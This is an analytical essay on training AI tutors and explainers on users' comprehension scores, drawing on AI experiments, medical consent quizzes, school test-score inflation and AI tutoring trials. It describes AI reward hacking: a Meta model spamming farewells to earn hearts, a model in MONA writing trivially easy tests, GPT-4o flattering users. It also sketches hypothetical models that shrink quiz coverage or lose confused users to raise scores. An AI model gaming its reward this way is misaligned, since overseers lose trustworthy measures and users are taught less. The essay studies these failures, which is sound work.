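Later work has used feedback from real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta partly to earn the heart reactions users can leave on its replies. They first built a predictor of these reactions, whose scores across ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users left hearts. They then rewarded a new model for scoring high on this predictor. In a live test, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the version without this reward.

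Pushing the reward too far also led the model to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so saying goodbye can earn one. Saying goodbye early also discourages users from asking another question. The predictor had an excellent record on models that had not been trained directly on its scores, but that record did not indicate that the farewells would appear. Han and colleagues did not test what users understood, so their result is only indirect evidence about comprehension rewards.

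An assistant's style can change what people ask even if the assistant was never rewarded for quiz scores. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a health chatbot that asked people about their circumstances with one that mostly gave answers. People using the chatbot that asked questions were much more likely to reply with details, such as whether a rash itched. People using the other more often asked a further question, changed the subject or left early. Quizzes generated from the two sets of conversations would therefore cover different material.

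Persuasive answers may also lead users to ask fewer questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants were more likely to ask a follow-up question when they disagreed with the AI's answer. This is a correlation, and the participants who disagreed may have known more. But if agreement itself reduces questioning, a model that learns to sound convincing will get fewer questions.

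Some systems write questions for the user to ask next. The WhatsApp chatbot in *WaLLM* (2025) is instructed to suggest six questions on topics its answer hasn't covered, so that people want to keep using it. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a shopping assistant's suggested queries. Neither system's goal is comprehension. If a developer rewarded such a system for users' scores on a quiz generated from the transcript, it could raise those scores by leaving hard topics out of its suggestions, without having to persuade anyone to drop them.

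### Models that write their own tests

The clearest demonstration of a model influencing its own test comes from programming. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash programming problems in plain language. The model first wrote test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program to solve the problem. The researchers rewarded it for writing valid and correct test cases, but not for covering the problem well, and for writing a program that passed them.

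With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. For instance, it might choose only inputs that share the same correct output, so a program could pass by always printing that output. The reward rose, but the score on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. A quiz could fail in the same way if the correct answer to every question were "call your doctor". Each question would pass an accuracy check, and a patient who noticed the pattern would get full marks.

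Farquhar and colleagues addressed the problem by no longer rewarding the test-writing step for the program's later success. Each step received only its own immediate reward plus, where needed, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. A model trained this way received less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

The same idea could work for a comprehension quiz if the developer rewarded the quiz writer for covering the subject well and kept users' scores out of its reward. It is harder to apply to the explaining model, because the overseer's estimate must not depend on what happened after the step, and a user's quiz score is that kind of outcome. A developer who wants to reward explanations for the understanding they produce therefore has to give up this protection for the explaining model. If the quiz is still based on the transcript, that model can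 keep hard topics out of the quiz however carefully the quiz writer works.

### Choosing what people practise

Scarlatos and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a mathematics tutor to make the student's next answer more likely to be correct, using a simulated student to predict that likelihood. A tutor can do this by explaining better or by asking an easier question. The researchers also scored each reply against a teaching rubric, which should discourage pointless questions. Adak and colleagues warn that such turn-by-turn signals are easier to optimize and "easier to turn into a proxy". For similar reasons, Macina and colleagues penalized tutors for reducing the student's remaining work "to a triviality", but their tutor still stopped asking students to work independently.

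The choice of reward can also change how many topics a tutor covers. In a course project at Stanford, two students compared three rewards for a tutor that chose personal-finance exercises from 16 concepts. The rewards were the expected score on 48 quiz questions that the tutor never used for practice, success in scenarios that combined two or three concepts, and an AI judge's opinion of the teaching. The tutors learned only from a fixed log of 10,002 sessions for each of three kinds of simulated student.

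Tutors trained on the quiz and scenario rewards taught similarly, but those trained on the judge's opinion taught very differently. With one kind of simulated student, the quiz-trained tutor spread its exercises over the equivalent of about 1.9 equally practiced concepts, compared with 4.8 for the judge-trained tutor. With another, the figures were 2.6 and 4.0. With the third, the quiz-trained tutor had the wider spread, 3.4 compared with 1.9. A developer who tested only one kind of simulated student could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which reward narrows teaching.

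The first two results are weak evidence that quiz rewards cause narrow teaching, because the quiz covered every concept and narrow teaching was a poor way to raise the score. The tutor trained on the judge's opinion scored higher on the quiz than the quiz-trained tutor, by about ten percentage points with the first simulated student and nine with the second. A tutor that only imitated the log was about as narrow as the quiz-trained one, so the quiz reward had probably failed to move the tutor away from its starting data. The judge's instructions, by contrast, explicitly favoured mastery of several concepts. The project has not been peer reviewed, and the tutors taught no human students.

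*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that choosing exercises can help real students. The researchers ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 students. Every student had the same course material and the same chatbot, which was told not to give direct answers. For a randomly chosen half of the students, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each practice problem. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

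The algorithm did not earn its reward from students' scores. Its reward for each problem was

r = 1 − 0.25 × |a − a*|

where a is the difficulty it chose, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard), and a* is the difficulty that suits the student's estimated skill. Giving an easy problem to someone ready for a very hard one earned 0.25 instead of 1.

To estimate skill, a language model counted each student's serious attempts at a problem, ignoring changes such as corrected typos. The algorithm calculated from these counts how quickly the student was learning. It modeled the extra effort a beginner needs as shrinking gradually with practice, and raised the target difficulty from easy to medium once 60% or less of that extra effort remained. Under this formula, a fast learner has 55% left after one easy problem and moves up immediately, while a slower learner might need three easy problems to reach 49%.

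At the end of the course, all the students took a written exam in person, without digital devices, and external graders marked it. Students with the personalized sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues say the average gain is equivalent, by some estimates, to six to nine months of schooling. According to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026), Chung called that conversion "not a perfect estimate", and as of July 2026 the draft had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

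The extra learning seems to have come from greater effort. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but differences in time spent and number of attempts statistically account for nearly all of the gain. The researchers did not assign effort at random, so they don't claim to have proved that it caused the gain.

Choosing the practice questions could help here because the algorithm had no control over the exam. Easier practice would have made students look more successful during the course without making the exam easier. The algorithm could therefore improve exam results only by changing something about the students, such as their knowledge or persistence. The course design also limited how much the algorithm could lower the difficulty. Teaching assistants checked the problems in advance, and in each module both groups had to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very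 hard problems, usually out of about 15.

The trial doesn't show what would have happened if the researchers had rewarded the algorithm for exam scores. The algorithm still couldn't have made the exam easier. But if the exam was similar every year, the algorithm could have learned to set mainly the kinds of problems that appeared on it.

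## What consent procedures and school tests show about rewarded scores

Hospitals and schools were testing comprehension long before anyone considered training an AI on it. Consent researchers mostly use the scores to compare ways of informing people, and little else depends on the results, so their studies show what a comprehension quiz measures when the stakes are fairly low. Studies of American schools show how people influence scores when the stakes are high, because test scores there have affected principals' careers, schools' funding and whether a child repeats a year.

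### Quizzes that repeat their own questions

People often agree to take part in medical research without understanding it. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) cites a review in which only 54% of patients and research participants adequately understood the aim of their study and 50% its risks. One remedy is to quiz people, correct their mistakes and quiz them again. *Incorporating a quiz into informed consent processes* (Molyneux, Gikonyo and colleagues, 2007) examines how people on the Kenyan coast reacted to a quiz that researchers gave to 189 mothers who had agreed to enrol their children in a malaria vaccine trial. *Are there adverse consequences of quizzing during informed consent for HIV research?* (Sugarman, Corneli and colleagues, 2011) describes quizzing as common in research consent.

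James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials in 2004 to see whether it works. Nishimura and colleagues later did the same with 54 interventions, accepting only randomized trials. The table gives the number of trials in which each kind of intervention significantly raised understanding scores.

| Intervention | Flory and Emanuel | Nishimura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz with feedback | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
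| Extended discussion | 3 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| Improved consent form | 6 of 15 | 9 of 22 |
| Video or computer presentation | 3 of 12 | 5 of 16 |

Quizzing succeeded in every trial in the 2004 review, but Flory and Emanuel distrusted the results. *Study needed on consent process*, an article for research ethics boards, reports their objection that these trials used the same wording in the intervention and the final questionnaire, so any improvement would reflect "rote memorization of the answers to questions". People who memorise an answer have learned that answer, but their scores can't show whether they learned anything more. Someone choosing a procedure by its success rate would have picked quizzing, which let people practise the test.

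Nishimura and colleagues object mainly that in most quiz trials only the people who failed a first quiz took another, which spoils the comparison between groups. They don't repeat the warning about memorisation. They found only one properly randomized quiz trial in the 2004 review. It involved 100 elderly volunteers, and those who made a mistake could repeat the quiz up to three times. They averaged 89%, compared with 69% for the control group, but the repeated quizzes had no significant effect on retention. An older trial led by the same researcher did find that corrective feedback improved retention.

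The other two trials in the newer count involved patients with mental illness. Those who were asked scripted questions as staff went through the consent information scored 10 or 11 points higher than the control group. With only 24 patients in one comparison and 32 in the other, these differences could be due to chance. Nishimura and colleagues conclude that quizzes may be effective but that the studies are too sparse to tell.

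Retakes can also raise a score without any learning. A patient who knows nothing, guesses among four options and tries a different one after each wrong guess has a 25% chance of being right on the first attempt and a 75% chance of being right by the third. A model rewarded for its users' final attempts would get a higher reward when a user works through the options than when a user stops to think and answers wrong. According to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials, multiple-choice questions measure recognition, because the correct answer is on the page, and scores may be lower when people have to say what they remember.

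Quizzes can still be useful for teaching. In *Testing with feedback improves recall of information in informed consent*, Roberts, Revenson and colleagues tested several versions of a 20-minute consent video on 120 undergraduates and found that quizzes with feedback improved recall. A developer could use quizzes to help patients remember, and measure success with different questions.

Nishimura and colleagues found that improved consent forms raised understanding scores by 2.23 standard deviations in eight studies of simulated consent. In three studies where people were deciding about real research, the gain was 0.57, and the uncertainty range included zero. This suggests that a method can look much better when tested on volunteers who have nothing at stake. Extended discussion showed the opposite pattern, but that comparison included only one real trial.

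### Teach-back in surgery

Teach-back should be harder to pass by memorising, since the patient must explain the information in her own words. The evidence from surgery is limited. The review by Seely and colleagues found three studies, one of them a follow-up to another.

In the largest test of comprehension among them, from 2010, patients facing one of four operations used a web-based consent tool. For some patients, when they were ready to sign, the tool prompted the clinician to test them on essential information and explain again where necessary. These patients scored 71.4% on a questionnaire of 23 to 26 items, compared with 68.2% for patients who used the tool without this step. The gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than one more correct answer. Coaching is an unlikely explanation, because a clinician who had fed patients the answers would probably have raised their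 scores much more.

A 2016 study of patients awaiting back surgery reported a longer-lasting effect. The patients took a 27-item true-or-false test, received corrected results, and then discussed what they knew with a nurse by phone. They did better than a control group on admission, at discharge and six months after surgery. If the later tests reused the 27 items, some of the advantage could come from remembering the corrections, though six months is a long time to remember them without understanding them. The third study mainly recorded that patients were highly satisfied with teach-back, which is a good reason to offer it but isn't evidence of comprehension.

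Results from other parts of medicine are mixed. In one study of heart-failure patients, teach-back improved knowledge immediately, but the effect weakened over time after discharge. In another, patients who were taught for longer retained more, but better knowledge was not associated with fewer hospital readmissions. A pooled analysis found 45% fewer readmissions within 30 days after teach-back at discharge, although Seely and colleagues caution that this result came from few trials and had a high risk of selection bias.

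Clinicians' reports of how often they use teach-back are unreliable. Seely and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time. They actually used it 2.5% of the time before training and 53% of the time after. A hospital that rewarded doctors for reporting teach-backs would have rewarded them for teach-backs they only believed they had done.

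### Recalling facts and drawing conclusions

Minnies, Hawkridge and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial*, tried to measure recall and understanding separately. They questioned 192 mothers in a rural district of South Africa within an hour after the mothers agreed to let researchers take blood from their babies for a tuberculosis study. Nine recall questions each offered three answers, one of which matched the consent document exactly. For eight further items, each mother marked statements about the study or her reasons for joining as true, false or "not sure".

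The mothers' median score was 66.7% for recall and 75% for understanding. Guessing gets a third of the recall questions right and about half of the true-or-false understanding items, so the higher understanding score may only mean that those items were easier to guess. It doesn't necessarily contradict the usual assumption that understanding is harder than recall.

Mothers' recall and understanding scores had a correlation of 0.37, so recall was a weak guide to understanding. Of the 29 mothers in the two lowest recall groups, 15 were in the highest group for understanding. Mothers who had completed at least seventh grade were much more likely to score above 75% on recall, but education had no clear association with understanding.

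The mothers' answers about benefits depended heavily on how the question was worded. About 37% chose the correct answer, that there were no immediate benefits, while 51% believed that taking part would protect their baby against tuberculosis. Yet 73% agreed that they had enrolled the baby "even though my baby will receive no extra treatment", and 45% said they had joined because the child might get better treatment. Some of these answers are compatible, since protection isn't quite the same as treatment. But a developer could still report that about a third or about three quarters of mothers understood they had nothing to gain, depending on which question the quiz used.

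An average score also doesn't show which question a person got wrong. A mother who answered eight of the nine recall questions correctly would score 89%, even if her one mistake was believing that the study would protect her baby. Minnies and colleagues suggest giving more weight to questions about benefits and the right to withdraw.

A more recent study found a much larger gap between recalling facts and drawing conclusions from them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025) tested 99 caregivers and 76 young patients at a Toronto hospital. Participants learned about a registry for children with a type of arthritis from either a video or a written form, then answered 12 true-or-false questions. Eleven questions tested facts, and the twelfth asked whether the person was eligible to take part, which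 required applying the registry's rules to their own case.

| | Video | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven factual questions | 90.8% correct | 89.3% correct |
| One inferential question | 35.2% correct | 35.6% correct |

Guessing would have produced a score of about 50% on the last question, so most people had reached the wrong conclusion and weren't just unsure. Most of them were ineligible, since only 20 of the 76 patients had the right kind of arthritis. Chan and colleagues suggest that inferential questions may be inherently harder or that neither format explained eligibility well enough. Patients may also have naturally assumed that a researcher who went through a consent form with them thought they could join.

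A single question is not much evidence, and this one may have been ambiguous. The participants had already joined the study comparing the two formats, so when asked about eligibility for "the study," they could have answered about that one. A caregiver might also have wondered whether "you" meant her or her child. The result does show that a high total score is little evidence that people can apply the facts they know, but it doesn't establish that they generally fail to.

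A model rewarded on quiz scores would gain little by fixing the problem. The video group's results give an average score of about 86%. Getting everyone to answer the inferential question correctly would add 5.4 points, while perfecting the eleven factual questions, which people already mostly got right, would add 8.4. If drilling facts is also easier than explaining how to apply them, the model will learn to drill facts first.

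Expert review may not reveal such an imbalance in a quiz. Chan and colleagues showed their questionnaire to 30 people involved in research, and 80% agreed that it adequately measured comprehension of the consent form.

### Self-rated and tested understanding

Participants in the Toronto study preferred the video by a wide margin, often because they found it easier to understand, but the two groups' comprehension scores showed no clear difference. The preference was more common among those who saw the video after the written form (85%) than among those who saw it first (62%). An approval score would therefore have favoured the video, by an amount that depended partly on viewing order.

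Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, compared self-ratings with test results. They asked 275 adults in Romania to read a description of a minor diagnostic procedure and answer eight multiple-choice questions about it. On average, people got 6.81 right and rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.35. People's ratings of how well they understood medical terminology were almost unrelated to their scores.

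Tănase and colleagues take this as a sign that patients often overestimate what they understand, but their figures don't establish that. The average score was 85% of the maximum and the average self-rating was also high, so people who felt they had understood mostly had. A weak correlation shows that self-ratings are poor at identifying which people understood, and it would be weak even if as many people underrated their understanding as overrated it. Most scores were also near the top of the scale, which left little variation for the ratings to match.

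The participants were volunteers recruited through social media and personal contacts. Most were well educated, and none was about to have the procedure. Emergency patients may be worse at judging their own understanding. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which most emergency patients misunderstood at least part of their discharge information, and most of those patients didn't know it. A self-rating could still help a developer decide whom to test further, but these results don't support using it as the reward.

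### When a second test checked the first

School researchers can check whether rising scores reflect learning by looking at a second test of the same subject that teachers haven't prepared students for. If students know more mathematics, they should do better on that test too.

Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues applied this check in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), which studied a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. In the first year of the new test, third graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years, scores returned to roughly their earlier level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, whose students scored about half a school year lower than students had when it was the official test.

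Students did well on whichever test their teachers knew and worse on the other. Mathematics teaching hadn't obviously improved or deteriorated, and the apparent recovery came largely from adjusting to the new test. The stakes were mild by later standards, mostly publicity and pressure to do well.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Stephen Klein, Laura Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP is a federal test that only a sample of students take, and its results have no consequences for their teachers. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose several times as much on the state test as on NAEP. The state test also showed the gap between white students and Black and Hispanic students closing rapidly, but NAEP did not. The results for fourth-grade mathematics were more encouraging, because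 Texas improved faster on NAEP than the country as a whole.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test that relied heavily on written answers, partly to give teachers something worth teaching to, and rewarded schools whose scores rose. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Sheila Barron, 1998) reports that fourth-grade reading scores on this test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's NAEP reading scores did not rise. In mathematics, gains on the state test were roughly four times those on NAEP. A graded teach-back is closer to Kentucky's written answers than to a multiple-choice quiz, and these results suggest that its format alone would not prevent score inflation.

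From 1996, Chicago put schools with low reading scores on probation and required students in certain grades to reach a minimum score or risk repeating the year. Brian Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that by 2000 scores on the city's test were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading than earlier trends predicted. Among younger students, however, the policy did not raise scores on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort. Teachers also spent less time on science and social studies, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for subjects with weaker incentives.

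Score inflation isn't the only possible cause of a gap between two tests. The state test may cover topics that the other test leaves out, and students may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. Different content is a less likely explanation in the district that switched tests, because the researchers compared scores on the same old test several years apart. That comparison doesn't fully rule out lower effort. But effort alone would have to explain a very large difference in Kentucky, where reading scores rose sharply on one test and didn't change on the other.

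### Altered answers and missing students

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had changed their students' answers, which raises scores without any teaching. They combined two signs of cheating: class scores that jumped one year and fell back the next, and unlikely patterns on the answer sheets. Such patterns included many students giving the same run of answers, or students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

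They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The school system later retested more than a hundred classes under controlled conditions. Classes the method had flagged lost about a year's progress or more, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers largely kept theirs. This is good evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching, and that a large gain isn't suspicious in itself.

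A school can also raise its average by changing who takes the test. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, David Figlio (2006) studied suspensions in Florida schools by comparing students involved in the same incident. Schools generally punished low-performing students more harshly than high-performing ones, and the difference grew substantially around the time of the state test, but only in the grades that took it. A suspended student could miss the exam, so schools were partly using discipline to choose who took it. Jacob found a related response in Chicago, where schools placed more students in special education.

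If a developer averages only completed quizzes, an AI system could raise its score by losing confused patients, even though it couldn't suspend anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are confused and would score 40%, and the rest would score 90%. If everyone takes the quiz, the average is 80%. If half of the confused patients give up before the quiz, the average rises to about 84% without anyone learning more.

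### In defence of teaching to the test

Teaching to a test is harmless, and often right, when the test covers everything the student needs to learn, such as a short list of warning signs. It becomes a problem when the test covers only a sample of that material, as when one question about a side effect might be used to measure general understanding of a drug's risks.

For this reason, many supporters of school accountability want tests that match the curriculum closely. Kentucky's experience shows the limits of that approach. Even when everything on a test is worth learning, the test can cover just a small share of what students should learn, and teachers who find out which share it usually covers can concentrate on that.

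Accountability has nevertheless produced some gains on tests without stakes. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) examined the federal law that required every American state to hold schools accountable for test scores. The study compared states where this was new with states that already had such a system. By 2007, the law had raised fourth graders' mathematics scores on NAEP, a test without stakes, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The study found no such gain in fourth-grade reading.

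A gain of that size is larger than most educational programmes achieve, and critics had expected the policy to produce only inflated scores. State test scores may still have been inflated, because NAEP measures what carried over to a different test, and scores on the state tests may have risen by more. A fair evaluation of a comprehension reward therefore compares it with what the model would have taught without the reward. If half of a 20-point gain disappears on new questions, the developer has found both score inflation and a 10-point improvement.

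### How far the comparison goes

Teachers and clinicians have professional norms that limit what they will do for a score. The estimate of cheating in Chicago was a minimum, but it suggests that most classes took the test honestly even though changing the answers would have raised their results. A model's earlier training may give it comparable habits, such as answering the question the patient actually asked. But training on a comprehension score can weaken any good habit that lowers the score, whereas a disappointing test result doesn't change a teacher's conscience.

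Models are also scored many more times than teachers. Over a thirty-year career, a teacher sees thirty annual results, each affected by much besides her teaching. A training run of 1,000 rounds, with eight conversations for each of 100 simulated patients per round, would produce 800,000 scores. Each score comes right after its conversation, so training can pick up small advantages that a teacher would never notice. The school district's scores took several years to recover after the new test arrived. A model might make a similar adjustment in days, so checking it with a second test once a year would be far too slow.

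Teachers are more dangerous optimizers than the training methods in the earlier experiments in one respect, because they can read last year's test, predict next year's and plan their lessons around it. Those training methods mostly reinforce what a model happens to try, so they can't reward a shortcut that never occurs in training. This difference shrinks as models get better at reasoning about how people will test their users.

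An AI's conversations with patients are much easier to inspect than a teacher's lessons or a resident's consent discussions, because a developer can keep every word the AI says. Jacob and Levitt had to infer from pencil marks what had happened in a classroom, and the residents' 60% would have gone unchallenged if nobody had checked what they did. If the model starts reciting the sentence that answers question three, the developer can find the round of training in which it began.

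## Field trials and deployed AI tutors

Developers who train a tutor on comprehension scores usually collect them during the conversation or just after it, because later results are slow and expensive to get. Field trials of AI tutors show how well these early scores predict what students can later do on their own.

### Practice with help, exams without it

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey took part in a trial of AI help with mathematics. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared three groups of classes over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

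During practice, one group had only course books and notes. Another also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4. The third had a guarded tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers. Those instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The scores below come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. For each group with AI, the score is the average for students without AI plus the tutor's estimated effect.

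| Support during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot would have looked better than books alone if judged by practice scores. Its students scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. The guarded tutor did no measurable harm, but its 36-point advantage in practice also disappeared on the exam. Withholding answers seems to have protected students' learning, but the practice score was still not a good measure of that learning.

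Students' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it that question, it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where it tended to make logical errors, students' practice scores fell steeply, but their scores on the matching exam problems showed no clear extra drop. If students had studied its reasoning, they would probably have repeated its errors on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the harm came mainly from students relying on the chatbot for answers, and much less from its mistakes.

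In the same estimates, on problems that the plain chatbot always got right, it raised practice scores by about 36 points, while the guarded tutor raised them by about 34. The guarded tutor's overall lead in practice therefore came largely from having the correct solutions. AI models have become much better at mathematics since 2023, so developers today might not be able to tell from practice scores whether a tutor gives hints or hands over answers.

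Students' own impressions were no more reliable. Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better. A reward based on self-ratings would have credited the guarded tutor with learning that didn't show up in exam scores.

Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial compares what they could do with and without help but doesn't measure what they remembered a week later.

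### Three right answers in a row

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) included a delayed test. In March 2026, more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, spent one lesson on practice software that showed short videos, set problems and displayed a worked solution after each mistake. A randomly chosen half of the students also had an AI tutor that offered hints about the first step and talked them through their mistakes. Separately, the researchers required half of all the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. About a week later, everyone took a four-question test.

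The three-in-a-row rule turned a comprehension score into a target for students rather than for a model. Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who reached three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Those under the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average but got only 1.2 more right. On the delayed test, they did no better than students who could move on freely.

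A student can get a streak just by answering more questions. If she has an even chance of getting each question right, she has a 12.5% chance of three in a row when she answers three questions and a 51% chance of at least one such streak when she answers ten. Oreopoulos and colleagues list lucky streaks, forgetting and a lack of effort on the later test as possible explanations, and they can't tell these apart. Four questions are also too few to rule out a small gain in knowledge. But the researchers assigned the rule at random, so the higher streak rate can't be due to stronger students, which makes this an unusually clear case of score inflation.

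Students with the AI tutor answered fewer questions and took longer over them, so a developer who rewarded the number of problems finished would have penalised it. Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor made the next answer after a mistake 8.5 points more likely to be right. A week later, 40.2% of these students answered the test question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor. (The two gains aren't directly comparable, because only students who made mistakes count towards the first.)

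If the tutor had no effect, a difference that large on the delayed test would occur about 6.5% of the time. The result is somewhat more convincing because the tutor made almost no difference on the corresponding question about a topic the students hadn't practised, which is what we would expect if it taught them something specific. FutureEd quotes Philip Oreopoulos as seeing "at least some hints" of value in the result.

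### Trials with better results

Other trials found larger benefits. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with an active-learning physics class at Harvard. This was a demanding comparison, since students in the earlier physics experiment learned more from active classes than from lectures. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that each student took one lesson of each kind, in random order, and that the AI lesson roughly doubled learning gains on an immediate test. KQED reports that the trial involved fewer than 200 undergraduates, who also felt more engaged and motivated with the AI.

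In that trial, students were more engaged and scored higher on the test, while spending less time learning. The tutor followed the same teaching principles as the class, so its success is some evidence that careful design can avoid the plain chatbot's problems. Students took the test immediately afterward, so it didn't measure how much of the gain lasted.

Google DeepMind and the online mathematics platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat. A human tutor wrote the messages in some sessions, while in others LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils solved 66.2% of problems on new topics after sessions with LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after sessions with human tutors alone.

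It is harder to prepare a pupil for problems on a new topic than for a retest on the old one, so this result is less likely to reflect teaching to the test. The gap is uncertain because there were so few pupils, and Oreopoulos and Low say only that those in the AI sessions did at least as well as the others. The trial also tested the model together with a supervisor who could stop messages that were wrong or gave too much away, so a developer who removed the supervisor would be deploying a different system from the one tested.

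### Students who barely use the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low's own trial lasted two years and covered 18 middle schools in the same Tennessee district. Students in randomly chosen grades used the practice site Khan Academy in their remedial math sessions and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo was instructed to coach students without giving answers.

The programme raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan instead emphasises 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. Neither figure isolates the AI tutor's effect. Oreopoulos and Low found gains similar to those from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor, so the extra practice could explain the entire improvement.

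Records from the second year show why the tutor may have added little. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were very short answers to the tutor's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

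Other programmes have reached even fewer students. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Stanford research brief that cites a study in which 40 to 47% of students working independently never used the AI platform.

This is a problem for a comprehension reward, which can only score conversations that take place. Suppose one tutor raises the scores of ten keen students by 20 points each, and another raises the scores of fifty students by 10 points each. The first earns a higher average reward per conversation, but the second produces two and a half times as much total improvement. Oreopoulos and Low avoid this bias by comparing all the students they assigned to the programme, including any who never opened the chat, with all those they didn't assign.

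Studies that compare frequent users with everyone else can mislead. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Arizona pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The regular users may already have been more motivated. Barshay also describes a randomised trial at the University of Maryland in which 15 of 30 professors added an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades.

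### What OpenAI measures and trains on

OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets quizzes instead of answering outright. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it ran on written instructions, which the company could revise quickly as students tried it. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best "through iteration and student feedback". That feedback could mean interviews, ratings or test results, and training on each would change a model's behaviour differently.

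OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (March 2026) gave early results from a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Some students had access to study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. Others used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but OpenAI found no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

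No group in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the microeconomics result can't show whether the guiding questions helped or whether any chatbot would have done as well. OpenAI says that what matters is whether the gains last, which these exam scores don't measure.

In the same announcement, OpenAI presented its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it is testing with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The suite automatically identifies "learning moments" in conversations and grades each on whether the student achieved their objective and whether the model taught well. It also tracks how the same students change over several months, includes standardised tests of memory and critical thinking, and can use exam scores from schools.

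One purpose of the suite is to "improve models based on those outcomes", but OpenAI doesn't specify which measures, if any, it would include in a reward. It doesn't claim in either announcement to reward a model for users' quiz scores. Other laboratories may reward models this way without having announced it.

Some parts of the suite would make much safer rewards than others. An automatic grader might count a student as successful because she writes "I get it now", and a model could learn to get students to write that. The model would have much less influence over an exam that a school sets and marks. The quizzes in study mode would make a particularly poor reward, because the model that teaches the material also writes the questions.

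In late April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI explained that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

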